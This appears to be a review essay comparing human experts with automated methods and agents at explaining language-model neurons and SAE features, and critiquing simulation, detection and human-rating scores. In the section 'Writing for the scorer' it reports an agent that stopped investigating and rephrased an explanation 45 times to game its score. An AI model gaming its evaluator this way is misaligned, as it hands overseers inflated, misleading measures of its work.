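Four experts each explained several neurons. Choi and colleagues then chose the one who scored consistently higher, a co-author of the paper, to explain 100 random neurons from across the model. The expert explained only one direction of each neuron, picked at random.

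The expert worked from the same pool of exemplars as the explainer, without seeing its explanations. After writing an explanation, the expert could check its simulation score on the validation texts and try again. The expert wrote an average of 3.01 explanations per neuron and took six hours in all, or 3.6 minutes per neuron.

Choosing the best of four people makes this a demanding baseline, but it selects for skill at writing explanations that the simulator can use. The results also come from one person, as did Paulo's explanations of GPT-2 features, and here that person had an interest in the automated method doing well.

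For the final comparison, the researchers took each side's best explanation on the validation texts and scored it on the test texts. They did this with two simulators. The first was a small Llama model that they had fine-tuned to predict activations. The second was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model that they only prompted, as in OpenAI's original method.

| Simulator | Expert | Automated method | Neurons on which the automated method scored higher |
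|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted Llama 70B | 0.34 | 0.38 | 65 of 100 |

Scoring on separate texts kept luck in picking the best of 25 from inflating the scores. In a check on 100 neurons, validation and test scores differed by only 0.04 on average.

The lead probably didn't arise by chance from which neurons the researchers sampled. The p-values are 4 × 10⁻⁹ for the first simulator and 0.02 for the second, which imply margins of error of about ±0.02 and ±0.03.

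The number of neurons each side won is harder to interpret. When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the example texts, the simulation scores of individual features were no more consistent than chance. Choi and colleagues, however, found a high correlation between validation and test scores, perhaps because the top 20 texts from such a large collection tend to be alike. Both sides also faced the same test texts, but a different draw could still change the winner on some neurons.

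With both simulators, the expert and the automated method tended to score high or low on the same neurons. This fits the earlier evidence that much of the shortfall comes from neurons that are hard to describe. The scores are far above those in OpenAI's comparison, but the neurons, texts and simulators all differ, so the difference doesn't show that people or models have improved by that much.

### Twenty-five attempts against three

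Choi and colleagues measured how the best score rises with the number of attempts, using the original GPT-4o-mini on 2,000 neurons. The average followed a power law, which levels off towards a ceiling:

S(k) = S∞ − c × k^(−α)

Here S(k) is the average score of the best of k explanations, S∞ is the ceiling, and c and α are constants. A curve fitted to the first 25 attempts correctly predicted the scores for up to 50.

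Suppose the ceiling is 0.65, c is 0.3 and α is 0.5, which are made-up but plausible values. A single attempt would then score 0.35 on average, the best of three would score 0.48, and the best of 25 would score 0.59. A person whose every attempt was as good as the model's would still finish 0.11 behind, only because they had fewer attempts, while the expert finished 0.06 behind.

We can reach a similar conclusion without assuming a curve by counting the neurons each side won. If the expert's three explanations and the model's 25 were equally good, each of the 28 would be equally likely to be the best, and the model would win on 25 neurons in 28, or 89 per cent. It won on 75 per cent, which is what we would expect if the expert's three explanations were worth about eight of the model's.

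This calculation somewhat favours the expert. Random variation in the test scores moves any comparison closer to an even split, and the model's 25 attempts probably included many near-duplicates, so it had fewer than 25 distinct attempts. But the result doesn't support the idea that the model writes better explanations than the expert, attempt for attempt. Scoring the best of the model's first three explanations, which already exist, would test this directly.

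The expert had an advantage too, because they could use each score to improve the next attempt. The explainer wrote all 25 of its attempts without receiving any scores. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) gave a model the same kind of feedback the expert had. It first separates a neuron's different meanings. GPT-4o then receives the earlier explanations of each meaning with their scores and writes eight new candidates, for up to five rounds. This raised average scores by about 0.05 on neurons from Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.06 to 0.10 on two other models.

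A gain of 0.05 is almost as large as the gap between the expert and the automated method. However, the refined explanations were produced with the feedback and up to 40 extra attempts, and Liu and colleagues compared them with explanations that had neither. They also seem to have measured the gain on the same texts they used to choose between candidates. We therefore can't tell from their result how much the expert gained from seeing the score, or how much GPT-4o-mini would have gained in the expert's place.

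### A simulator trained on machine-written explanations

Choi and colleagues trained their simulator in two stages. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict neurons' real activations on texts, using explanations picked at random from those GPT-4o-mini had written. They then used this first simulator to find the best explanation of each of 2,000 more neurons, and trained the final simulator on those explanations.

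The simulator therefore learned what GPT-4o-mini's phrases tend to mean, but it was not trained on human explanations in the same way. If GPT-4o-mini often writes "technical terms" for neurons that respond to a few particular words, the simulator can learn to predict activity on just those words. A person who used the same phrase in its ordinary sense would get a lower score. The explainer was in turn trained on explanations that scored well in simulation, so the two models may have adapted to each other. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator could learn patterns that people cannot interpret, which could lead it to favour explanations that people find less clear.

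Transluce's own example shows how much small differences can matter. The automated method described one neuron as responding to "technical terms related to reinforcement learning", a way of training AI systems by reward, and gave three examples. The expert wrote nearly the same thing but gave seven examples, including "efficiency" and "outcome measures". The automated explanation scored 0.83 and the expert's scored 0.74. Most readers would learn the same thing from either, but the 0.09 difference is larger than the average gap between the expert and the automated method. The expert's broader examples may have led the simulator to predict activity in the wrong places, which would be a fair reason for a lower score.

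The researchers checked for this bias with the second simulator, which wasn't trained on GPT-4o-mini's explanations of neurons. The automated method still scored higher than the expert, so its lead doesn't depend entirely on the fine-tuning. The lead shrank from 0.06 to 0.04, but both scores fell by about 38 per cent. If the fine-tuned simulator had strongly favoured machine-written explanations, the automated method's score should have fallen by a larger percentage than the expert's. The margins of error are too wide to rule out a modest bias.

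The second simulator is only a partial check, because the explanations it scored came from the same unequal numbers of attempts, and the explainer had still learned from explanations chosen by simulation. It also belongs to the same family of models as the first simulator, so the two may have similar biases. Neither result shows which explanations a person would understand better.

A later study suggests caution about small leads like this. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to explain SAE features, using labels from Neuronpedia as the correct answers. They also trained a simulator on Neuronpedia labels, following Transluce's approach. The labels scored 0.433 on held-out features, while two versions of the explainer, which had learned to imitate such labels, scored 0.451 and 0.456. The explainer may have smoothed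 out mistakes in individual labels, which would be a real improvement, or its wording may have been easier to simulate.

Some of a simulator's score may not come from the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) trained a small model to predict activations on Neuronpedia's excerpts. It scored 0.526 with explanations, and a version trained without them scored 0.438, or 83 per cent as much. Neuronpedia usually crops an excerpt so that the most active token is in the middle, a pattern the model could learn without understanding anything.

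Transluce cut its web texts at random points, so its simulator could not use that shortcut. The simulator could still have learned which kinds of token tend to activate neurons in general. This would raise both the expert's scores and the automated method's, so it can't easily explain the gap, but it would make 0.61 less impressive. Scoring each neuron with an explanation written for another would measure the effect.

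Chen's results are more reassuring about the second simulator. An ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted in OpenAI's original way, scored 0.194 with the right explanations of SAE features and 0.019 with shuffled ones. It evidently used the explanations, and a 70B model with a similar prompt probably does too.

A simulator's limited knowledge could also discourage the kind of explanation people are best at. Liu and colleagues applied Transluce's approach to a neuron and got a long description containing a list of eight American cities, including Corvallis, Rolla, Pullman and Orono, and the observation that a university often appears nearby. All eight are college towns. A person who noticed this could explain the neuron as "college towns", but that would help only a simulator that can identify Rolla as one. An expert who can see the score will soon learn that listing the names is safer.

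### Mostly top-activating texts

Four-fifths of the scoring texts were those that activate the neuron most strongly. This selection suits explanations that describe a neuron's strongest activations and, like OpenAI's scoring, seldom penalises broad explanations. Choi and colleagues accept that their scores don't represent a neuron's full range of behaviour. They sometimes found that a neuron's weaker activations mattered for the behaviour they wanted to understand.

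In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested Transluce's published explanations of 1,000 neurons from one layer. They had GPT-4o-mini judge whether texts from across each neuron's activation range contained the concept in its explanation. They used these judgements to calculate purity, which is high when only texts containing the concept activate the neuron strongly.

Many explanations had high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% with the highest simulation scores had lower purity than the explanations as a whole and were only marginally better on two other measures. An explanation can have low purity because the neuron is polysemantic, but the explanations Puri and colleagues wrote for the same neurons had much higher purity. They attribute the difference to Transluce training the explainer on explanations chosen for their simulation scores.

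Puri and colleagues' own explanations did slightly worse on clarity, which measures how reliably texts written to fit the explanation activate the neuron, so the two sets of explanations have different strengths. Puri and colleagues did not test the expert's explanations. Those could have developed the same fault, because the expert was revising to raise the same simulation score.

Transluce noticed the problem in its own tools, which let users search the explanations and adjust neurons to change the model's behaviour. Neurons whose explanations mentioned the Bible were active on unrelated texts. Choi and colleagues concluded that such uses need more precise explanations and a score that measures precision. Someone steering a model needs to know when a neuron is active outside its usual subject, which is hard to judge from a score of 0.61 or 0.55.

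### Four and a half cents a neuron

The automated method's strongest advantage is its low cost. Explaining all 458,752 neurons cost $15,951 for GPT-4o-mini and $5,174 for computing time to run the simulator, or about 4.6 cents per neuron. The token count suggests that this covers both directions of each neuron, which would make it about 2.3 cents per explanation. Training the models and paying the researchers would add to the total.

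At 3.6 minutes each, the expert would need about 27,500 hours to explain every neuron in one direction. That is nearly 14 years of full-time work, or 28 years for both directions. At $50 an hour, each explanation would cost $3, about 130 times as much as an automated one. The whole database would cost about $2.75 million instead of $21,000.

At these prices, an attempt costs about a dollar for the expert and less than a tenth of a cent for the model, so anyone who needs the explanations has no reason to limit the model to three attempts. Comparing the model's 25 attempts with the expert's three is reasonable for that purpose, but it is a poor way to decide whether a model understands neurons better than an expert does.

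Researchers still use the database. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a study of how the model handles ethical questions, relies on Transluce's explanations and on groups of neurons with similar explanations. Before forming these groups, Transluce's software uses GPT-4o-mini to shorten every explanation, so wording that raised a simulation score by a few hundredths of a point may be lost.

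## Interpretability researchers against Delphi and an agent

Transluce's expert, who could see the scores, did slightly worse than the automated method. In a later study, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared interpretability researchers who wrote for accuracy with Delphi, EleutherAI's software for explaining features, and with an agent that could run experiments. The researchers did much worse than both. On 27 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, their explanations averaged 67.6 per cent across three scores, compared with 81.6 for the agent and 83.8 for Delphi.

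Parkhamchuk and Payne did this work in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentored AI safety research programme, and published it on the forum LessWrong rather than in a peer-reviewed paper. They suggest that the scores have a ceiling, perhaps set by the quality of the SAE features. Their figures are more consistent with the scorer being unable to use what the experts wrote.

### Nineteen failures in fifty explanations

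The study began with a check of Delphi's explanations by hand. It covered the first 50 features of an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 20 of the model. Parkhamchuk and Payne wanted an explanation to:

- account for most of the feature's activations
- take no more than one or two short sentences
- hold up on edge cases and weaker activations
- have clear boundaries
- mention any clear effect on the model's output.

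Nineteen of the 50 explanations, or 38 per cent, failed at least one of these criteria.

| Failure | Explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Output-centric feature described by its input | 7 | Feature 11, discussed below |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u" |
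| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words on days and time ranges, where 14 words would do |

With 50 features, the true failure rate could be from about 26 to 52 per cent. The rate also depends on strict criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne chose and applied themselves. Only two of the explanations were false. Many of the others described something real about the feature but misstated its scope or left out its effect.

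People wrote explanations of the same 50 features, but the post doesn't give a failure rate for their explanations. Anyone would find it hard to cover most of a feature's activations and edge cases in one or two sentences, so some of the 19 failures may reflect the difficulty of the task. Someone could find out how many by grading both sets without knowing who wrote each explanation.

### An agent with a researcher's tools

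Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to avoid these failures. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and had tools similar to those on Neuronpedia. The agent looked at exemplars, weaker activations and the tokens that the feature promotes, formed a hypothesis, and tested it on new texts. It could then score its explanation and revise it.

The most useful tool let the agent test a hypothesis by writing texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, pairs that differed only in the supposed cause, or edge cases designed to prove the hypothesis wrong. For example, one feature seemed to respond to "video". By testing sentences about music videos, the agent found that the feature responds to recorded evidence rather than to videos in general.

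The agent could also steer the model, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes and seeing how the text changes. Steering worked best at strengths of about 2 to 3, and higher values produced gibberish.

The agent did better on some features where Delphi had failed. Delphi attributed one feature to the word "on", while the agent correctly found that it responds to nouns related to television. But the agent also lost track of early findings in runs of up to 350,000 tokens, and it sometimes replaced a correct explanation with a worse one. Letting it save notes and reread them before writing the final explanation helped.

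Each feature cost between $0.39 and $1.70 to explain, so explaining all 16,000 features of this one SAE would cost roughly $6,000 to $27,000. Transluce paid about two cents per explanation.

### The experts' scores

The experts worked on Neuronpedia, where they could read exemplars, try their own prompts and steer the model. This gave them tools similar to the agent's and much better than the fixed set of excerpts Delphi gives its explainer. The post doesn't report how many experts took part, how long they spent on each feature, or whether they saw any scores.

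Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the explanations for both automated methods and scored all three sets. The table shows each set's average score in per cent and the number of features on which it scored highest.

| | Experts | Agent | Delphi | Agent's lead over experts | Delphi's lead over experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 22.9 | 27.1 |
| Fuzzing | 58.9 | 76.5 | 78.8 | 17.6 | 19.9 |
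| Embedding | 85.9 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Average of the three | 67.6 | 81.6 | 83.8 | 14.0 | 16.2 |
| Features with the highest score | 1 | 13 | 13 | | |

The post's summary gives "58% vs 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi", but 58% is the experts' detection score, while the other two figures are averages over all three scores. On the three-score average, the experts trailed the agent by 14 points and Delphi by 16. On detection alone, they trailed the agent by 23 points and Delphi by 27.

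Even the smaller gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of features. If scores vary between features about as much as they did for Paulo and colleagues, the standard error of a difference between two averages over 27 features is at most about 4 points. But the difference between Delphi and the agent is only 2.2 points, with 13 wins each, and could easily be chance.

The experts were almost level on the embedding scores, which come from a separate encoder and so don't depend on how Haiku reads the explanations. They had evidently found roughly the right subject for most features, and nearly all of their deficit arose when Haiku had to apply what they had written. But the embedding score is a coarse measure and might miss real differences in accuracy.

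The experts also did much worse than the person in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, who scored about 75 per cent on both detection and fuzzing with features of Gemma 2 9B. The features and the scorer were different, so we can't compare the figures directly. But people are unlikely to have become so much worse at explaining features of such similar models, and the gap probably has more to do with what they were trying to write.

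### Careful explanations that scored badly

Parkhamchuk and Payne give three examples of expert explanations that scored badly but that they consider accurate. Some of the examples support this view better than others.

Feature 1 responds to "so far". Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent on detection. The expert wrote that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This explanation scored 59 per cent.

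The expert's explanation includes everything in Delphi's and adds "thus far" and "to date". Delphi's near-perfect score implies that almost all of the activating texts contained "so far", so a careful reader of the expert's version would have accepted them too. That reader could lose points only on inactive texts containing one of the added phrases, which should be rare in a random sample.

To score 59 per cent, Haiku must have made many mistakes. At the extremes, it could have rejected every inactive text but recognised only 18 per cent of the active ones, or recognised every active text but also accepted 82 per cent of the inactive ones. It may have taken the explanation to mean that any "so" or "to" would do. The low score reflects how Haiku used the explanation and is little evidence of whether the explanation was right.

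The expert described feature 7 as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. This description scored 30.5 per cent on detection and 26.5 per cent on fuzzing, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Reversing every answer would have given 69.5 and 73.5 per cent, so Haiku's answers were related to the feature, but in the wrong direction. Haiku may have applied a different definition of "nonstandard" from the expert's.

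But the expert could also have been wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne say the explanation proved accurate in manual testing, which presumably means trying prompts on Neuronpedia. Such a test shows whether the feature activates on examples the expert thought of, but not whether those examples resemble the ordinary text in which the feature is usually active. A second person could help check the explanation by using it to predict activations.

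The expert wrote that feature 11 "anticipates the next token being related to applications". This explanation scored 55 per cent on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5 per cent. Detection tests only how well an explanation describes the input, and the expert was describing the token that would follow it.

### Describing a feature by its output

Feature 11 is output-centric, meaning that it is best described by its effect on the next token. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, show why this distinction matters with a feature that activates on phrases such as "a full out bidding war" and "only way Amazon wins this game". An explainer that saw only these texts described the feature as relating to bidding and offers in a competitive context. But the tokens that the feature promotes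 are "war", "War", "wars" and the equivalents in other languages. From the texts and the promoted tokens together, they conclude that the feature promotes the idea of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "culture war".

They propose two ways to find such effects without collecting exemplars. One, called VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token:

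w = W × LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the feature's direction inside the model, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns the result into one number for each token in the vocabulary. The feature most promotes the tokens with the highest numbers in w and most suppresses those with the lowest. A language model reads the top and bottom 50 tokens and writes a description.

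The other method, TokenChange, fixes the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 random texts, then measures which tokens become more or less likely. This takes more computation than a single multiplication, but it measures the feature's effect directly.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also scored descriptions in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, they had the model continue openings such as "I think that" while they amplified the feature, then did the same with two random features. A judge model read the description and picked which of the three sets of texts it matched, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

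Descriptions based on exemplars generally did better on the input test, and those based on promoted tokens did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best results on both tests for most models. On Gemma-2 2B, the model that Parkhamchuk and Payne studied, the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points. An exception was Transluce's published explanations, which scored highest on the input test because Transluce had selected them for that.

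These results suggest that Delphi's descriptions of the input may be correct but incomplete, whereas Parkhamchuk and Payne say that all automated methods give wrong explanations of output-centric features. The expert's description of the output may also be correct but incomplete. If the expert had also said which texts activate feature 11, the explanation would probably have scored higher on detection and been more useful. The output test would show whether the expert was right about applications.

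Output-centric features can explain only a small part of the experts' 27-point deficit to Delphi in average detection score. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15 per cent of features are output-centric, which would be about four of the 27 features. If the experts lost 30 points on each of these, as they did on feature 11, their average would fall by only 4.5 points.

### Whether the scores have a ceiling

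The agent had better tools than Delphi but scored no higher. Parkhamchuk and Payne brought in the experts to find out whether the agent was at fault or whether the scores had a ceiling that neither method could pass. The experts scored even lower, which Parkhamchuk and Payne took as "weak evidence that the ceiling is real". They suggested that many SAE features have no clean one-sentence explanation.

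SAE features have known faults that make this plausible. A feature may cover only part of a concept because the SAE has split the concept between several features, or it may fail to activate on some cases because a more specific feature activates on them instead. A feature can also be polysemantic. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a feature's weaker activations, which make up over 98 per cent of the total, are much less consistent than the exemplars.

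They also grouped the 27 features by how much of their total activation falls on a single token. The table gives each method's average over the three scores, in per cent. The last column seems to be the average of the highest score on each feature.

| Share of activation on the commonest token | Features | Experts | Agent | Delphi | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 70.0 | 91.6 | 89.5 | 91.6 |
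| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 70.2 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 89.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 79.0 |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 59.5 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 76.7 |

Scores fall as activation spreads over more tokens, so some features are harder than others for every method. The agent's and Delphi's scores correlated at 0.81 across features. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this to mean that the two methods produce explanations in a similar style, but the correlation would also arise if the same features were hard for both.

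Differences in difficulty don't show that there is a ceiling on scores, however. The "best" column records the highest score anyone got, which would probably rise with more attempts, as it did in Transluce's tests. Parkhamchuk and Payne wrote a simple script that tried several strategies for explaining each feature and kept the highest-scoring result, and it beat both Delphi and the agent. They don't report by how much, or whether they scored the winning explanations again on new texts, so part of the gain could be luck. But if the gain was real, neither Delphi nor the agent had reached a limit.

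The experts' results also count against a ceiling set by poor features. Parkhamchuk and Payne write that any method does well on features concentrated on one token, and that all three methods converge on the difficult ones. In their table, however, the experts were 22 points behind the best score on the five most concentrated features and 17 points behind on the most diffuse. Those five each give at least half their activation to one token, so they should be easy for an expert with Neuronpedia to recognise. If poor features were holding the experts back, they should have done nearly as well as the other methods on these five.

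Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that the experts tried to cover weak activations and exceptions, and that Haiku handled these qualifications poorly. This explanation fits the figures better. If so, the problem lies in the scorer, and improving the SAE would not fix it. It would also mean that detection and fuzzing can rank a worse explanation above a better one, at least with a small model as the scorer.

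Thorough explanations can still score well. EleutherAI's standard detection test draws activating texts from the whole range of activation, so an explanation that covers the weaker activations should do better if the scorer can apply it. For example, Paulo and colleagues' explanation of the "buffer" feature scored higher once it included "buff" and "Buffy". But that explanation named words to look for, and those are much easier to apply than a rule about nonstandard grammar.

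We also don't know that the experts' explanations were better. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged them by their own five criteria, which the experts had written their explanations to meet. Scoring the same 27 explanations with a more capable model would be an easy first check. If the experts' scores rose a lot while Delphi's barely moved, Haiku was the problem. If the experts' scores stayed near 58 per cent, their explanations were more likely wrong or too vague to use.

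Other researchers have had more success with agents. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports that an agent improved on one-shot explanations for Gemma-2 models on several measures. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* argues that features may seem impossible to explain only because earlier studies, of people as well as models, usually allowed one attempt at an explanation. *SAGE* (2025) also has an agent test and refine several explanations of a feature, partly to deal with polysemantic features. These projects use different tests from Parkhamchuk and Payne's, but they are a reason not to conclude that one agent failed to beat Delphi because of the features.

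### Writing for the scorer

The agent could see its score while it worked, which changed its behaviour. On feature 7, it tested four theories over five rounds, then stopped investigating and rephrased its explanation 45 times to try to improve its score by 2 per cent.

A gain that small may be noise. If the scores of 45 equally good phrasings varied randomly with a standard deviation of just 1 point, the best would score about 2.2 points above the average. The agent would then have spent most of its effort finding the phrasing that happened to score highest.

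The score also affected which tools the agent used. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave the agent steering so that it could recognise output-centric features, but it rarely steered, because describing a feature's effect doesn't raise detection or fuzzing scores. As they revised the agent's instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's. They conclude that everything they tried drifted towards "gaming the scoring method".

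Delphi wrote its explanations in one pass, without feedback from the scores, and still scored level with the agent or slightly ahead. It tends to name the most obvious tokens, which suits a scorer that looks for those tokens in a text. Parkhamchuk and Payne found the agent's explanations shorter and easier to read, but this did not raise its scores.

The experts had no such incentive to write explanations that score well with Haiku, so their low scores don't show how well they would do if they tried. Someone who had seen the result for feature 1 would soon learn to write "so far" and leave out the rest. That would probably close much of the gap without improving anyone's understanding of the feature. An expert could also put the main pattern in a short first sentence and the exceptions in a second. Scoring the first sentence alone and then with the second would show how much the exceptions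 lower the score.

### Explainers from 2026

Researchers have rarely compared newer explainers with people. The only known comparison of a 2026 method with human-written explanations is in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, and it covers two SAE features from a vision model, one for branches and one for water. The explainer was Google's language model Gemma, which read captions of 16 patches in each image instead of seeing the image. People saw the images with the activations marked.

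Gemma and the people then used their own explanations to predict activations on new images. Gemma's simulation score was 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63.

These averages leave out five of the 21 participants, whose explanations of both features were missing or too vague, so this selection favored the humans. But most people also wrote "branches" and "water", and the researchers concluded that prediction was the harder part, so Gemma's lead doesn't show that it explained the features better. People's scores varied a great deal, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.31. Gemma scored about one standard deviation above the human average on each feature, so a few of the 16 people probably matched or beat it.

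The participants who were best at recognising images without the concept had written more detailed explanations. Detail seems to have helped participants when they used their own explanations, whereas Haiku did badly with the detailed explanations people had written. This evidence is weak because it comes from only two features and a few participants.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are the best-known new method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports no comparison with human-written explanations. An NLA describes everything the model represents at a single token, whereas Delphi explains one feature across many texts.

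An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One turns the activations at a token into a few short paragraphs, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from those paragraphs. Training rewards text that allows a good reconstruction. The researchers measure this as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the list of activations, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average list of activations, and E is the average over many tokens. The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Anthropic's NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

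People took part only to check the automated graders. For example, two of the researchers read 186 NLA explanations for signs that the model represented its situation as a test, and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent. The explanations usually get the general themes right but often include false details about the model's input text.

A person could provide a baseline for NLAs by reading the text up to a given token and writing down what the model is probably representing there. The second model could then try to reconstruct the activations from that description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did much the same with Claude Opus 4.5 to prepare their NLAs for training, having it read texts and describe what a model would be thinking about at the end of each. After learning from these descriptions, but before the main training, the NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4.

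The reconstructing model learned from machine-written text, so it might work better with machine-written explanations, as Transluce's simulator might. But paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, so a person's wording probably wouldn't lower them much either.

Like Delphi, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) and *SAEExplainer* (2026) explain SAE features. *SAEVerbalizer* works directly from a feature's direction inside the model, without exemplars. Three people tested *SAEExplainer*'s explanations by using them to pick out activating texts, but they didn't write any explanations themselves. Neither method is known to have been compared with human-written explanations.

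Methods that read activations might not easily beat a person who sees only the text. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

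## People as judges and predictors

Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts may have done badly because a small model misread their explanations. Having people score the explanations would avoid that problem, but the usual way of asking people for a judgement favours explanations that are too broad, and crowd workers make many mistakes. For some scoring tasks, a model now does about as well as several hundred crowd ratings.

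### Raters who see only the top exemplars

In most human evaluations, raters look at the inputs that activate a neuron most and say whether an explanation describes them. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2014, and later studies of vision neurons copied them. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues show that the resulting score is simply recall:

recall = Σ aᵢcᵢ / Σ aᵢ

Here aᵢ is 1 if input i is among those that activate the neuron most and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is 1 if at least half the raters say the input fits the explanation. It makes no difference whether the explanation fits inputs outside the top group, because aᵢ is 0 for all of them.

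This misses a pattern in the full scores for their "pet" neuron, which activates on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't separate "animal" from "pet", and precision can't separate "dog" or "cat" from "pet". Only intersection over union singles out the right answer.

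One of the clearest results in favour of people is weaker because the blind raters, who accepted 91 per cent of human phrases and 71 per cent of Network Dissection's, saw only top images. When a person wrote "horizontal lines" and the program wrote "crosswalk", the human phrase would have fitted every picture of a crosswalk, whether or not the neuron responded to other lines. Some of the people's lead may therefore have come from writing broader phrases. OpenAI's contractors also saw random texts when they rated GPT-4's explanations, so they had some chance of noticing overly broad explanations.

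### Missing and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 ways of scoring an explanation with two checks that any reliable score should pass. Both checks start from the correct explanation of a neuron and a list of the inputs that fit it.

- In the missing labels test, they remove a random half of the inputs from the list, as if the explanation were too narrow.
- In the extra labels test, they double the length of the list by adding random inputs, as if the explanation were too broad.

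The score should fall in both cases. It passes if it falls by more than a thousandth of its range for over 90 per cent of neurons, both real ones and simulated ones that match their explanation perfectly. The table gives the percentage of real neurons for which each score fell. The last column lists comparisons in which people's explanations were scored in a similar way.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Similar scores in |
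|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | Network Dissection |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 | EleutherAI |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 | OpenAI, Transluce |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8 | 99.3 | SASC, MAIA |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | |
| F1 score | 93.7 | 99.8 | |
| Intersection over union | 93.6 | 99.8 | |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4 | 99.9 | |

Only the last three scores in the table pass. Cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve also passed.

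Most of the failures happen because neurons activate rarely. For example, a neuron might be active on one input in 1,000, and its explanation might cover those inputs and an equal number of others. Half of the inputs the explanation covers are then false alarms, but they make up only about one in 1,000 of the inactive inputs. Balanced accuracy therefore barely falls, from 1 to 0.9995, while the F1 score falls to 0.67 and the correlation to 0.71.

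Correlation passes the test on a full set of inputs but fails when half of the inputs are top-activating. This selection makes correlation behave more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations that OpenAI had scored above 0.8.

A further experiment used neurons whose correct explanation is known, such as the output neurons of a classifier. The researchers scored every neuron with every candidate explanation and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones, on a scale from about 0 for guessing to 1. Correlation over all inputs did best, at 0.88. Correlation over top and random inputs got 0.66, slightly below recall at 0.67.

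The extra labels test adds labels at random, but someone who writes too broad an explanation usually picks a related category. When the researchers instead added the other members of a real category, the results were almost the same. Passing both tests doesn't prove that a score is good. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

### What it costs to ask about every image

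If correlation over all inputs is the best score, people have to judge inputs from the whole collection. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made this affordable for vision neurons. Raters on Mechanical Turk saw an explanation and 15 images, and selected the images that contained the concept without seeing the neuron's activations. The researchers then compared the raters' labels with the activations, so the raters acted as simulators who could only predict "active" or "inactive".

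A task of 15 images cost 6 cents including fees, or 0.4 cents per image. Having three raters label all 50,000 images in the collection would cost $600 for one explanation of one neuron. A small random sample is cheaper but nearly useless for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain the concept, a random sample of 180 has an 84 per cent chance of containing none of them.

The researchers therefore chose images by importance sampling, which draws informative items more often and then corrects for having done so. A correlation is an average of products:

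r = (1/N) Σ āᵢc̄ᵢ

Here N is the number of images, and āᵢ and c̄ᵢ are the activation and the concept label for image i, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Images with a large product matter most, so ideally the researchers would draw each image with a probability proportional to |āᵢc̄ᵢ|. The labels are unknown before the study, so they used estimates from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image.

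To correct for the uneven sampling, they multiply each product by p/q, where p is the image's probability in a uniform draw and q is the probability they used. An image that is 100 times as likely to be drawn as in a uniform draw therefore counts for a hundredth as much. They also make a fifth of the draws uniformly, so every image can appear and none can count more than five times as much as it would in a uniform sample.

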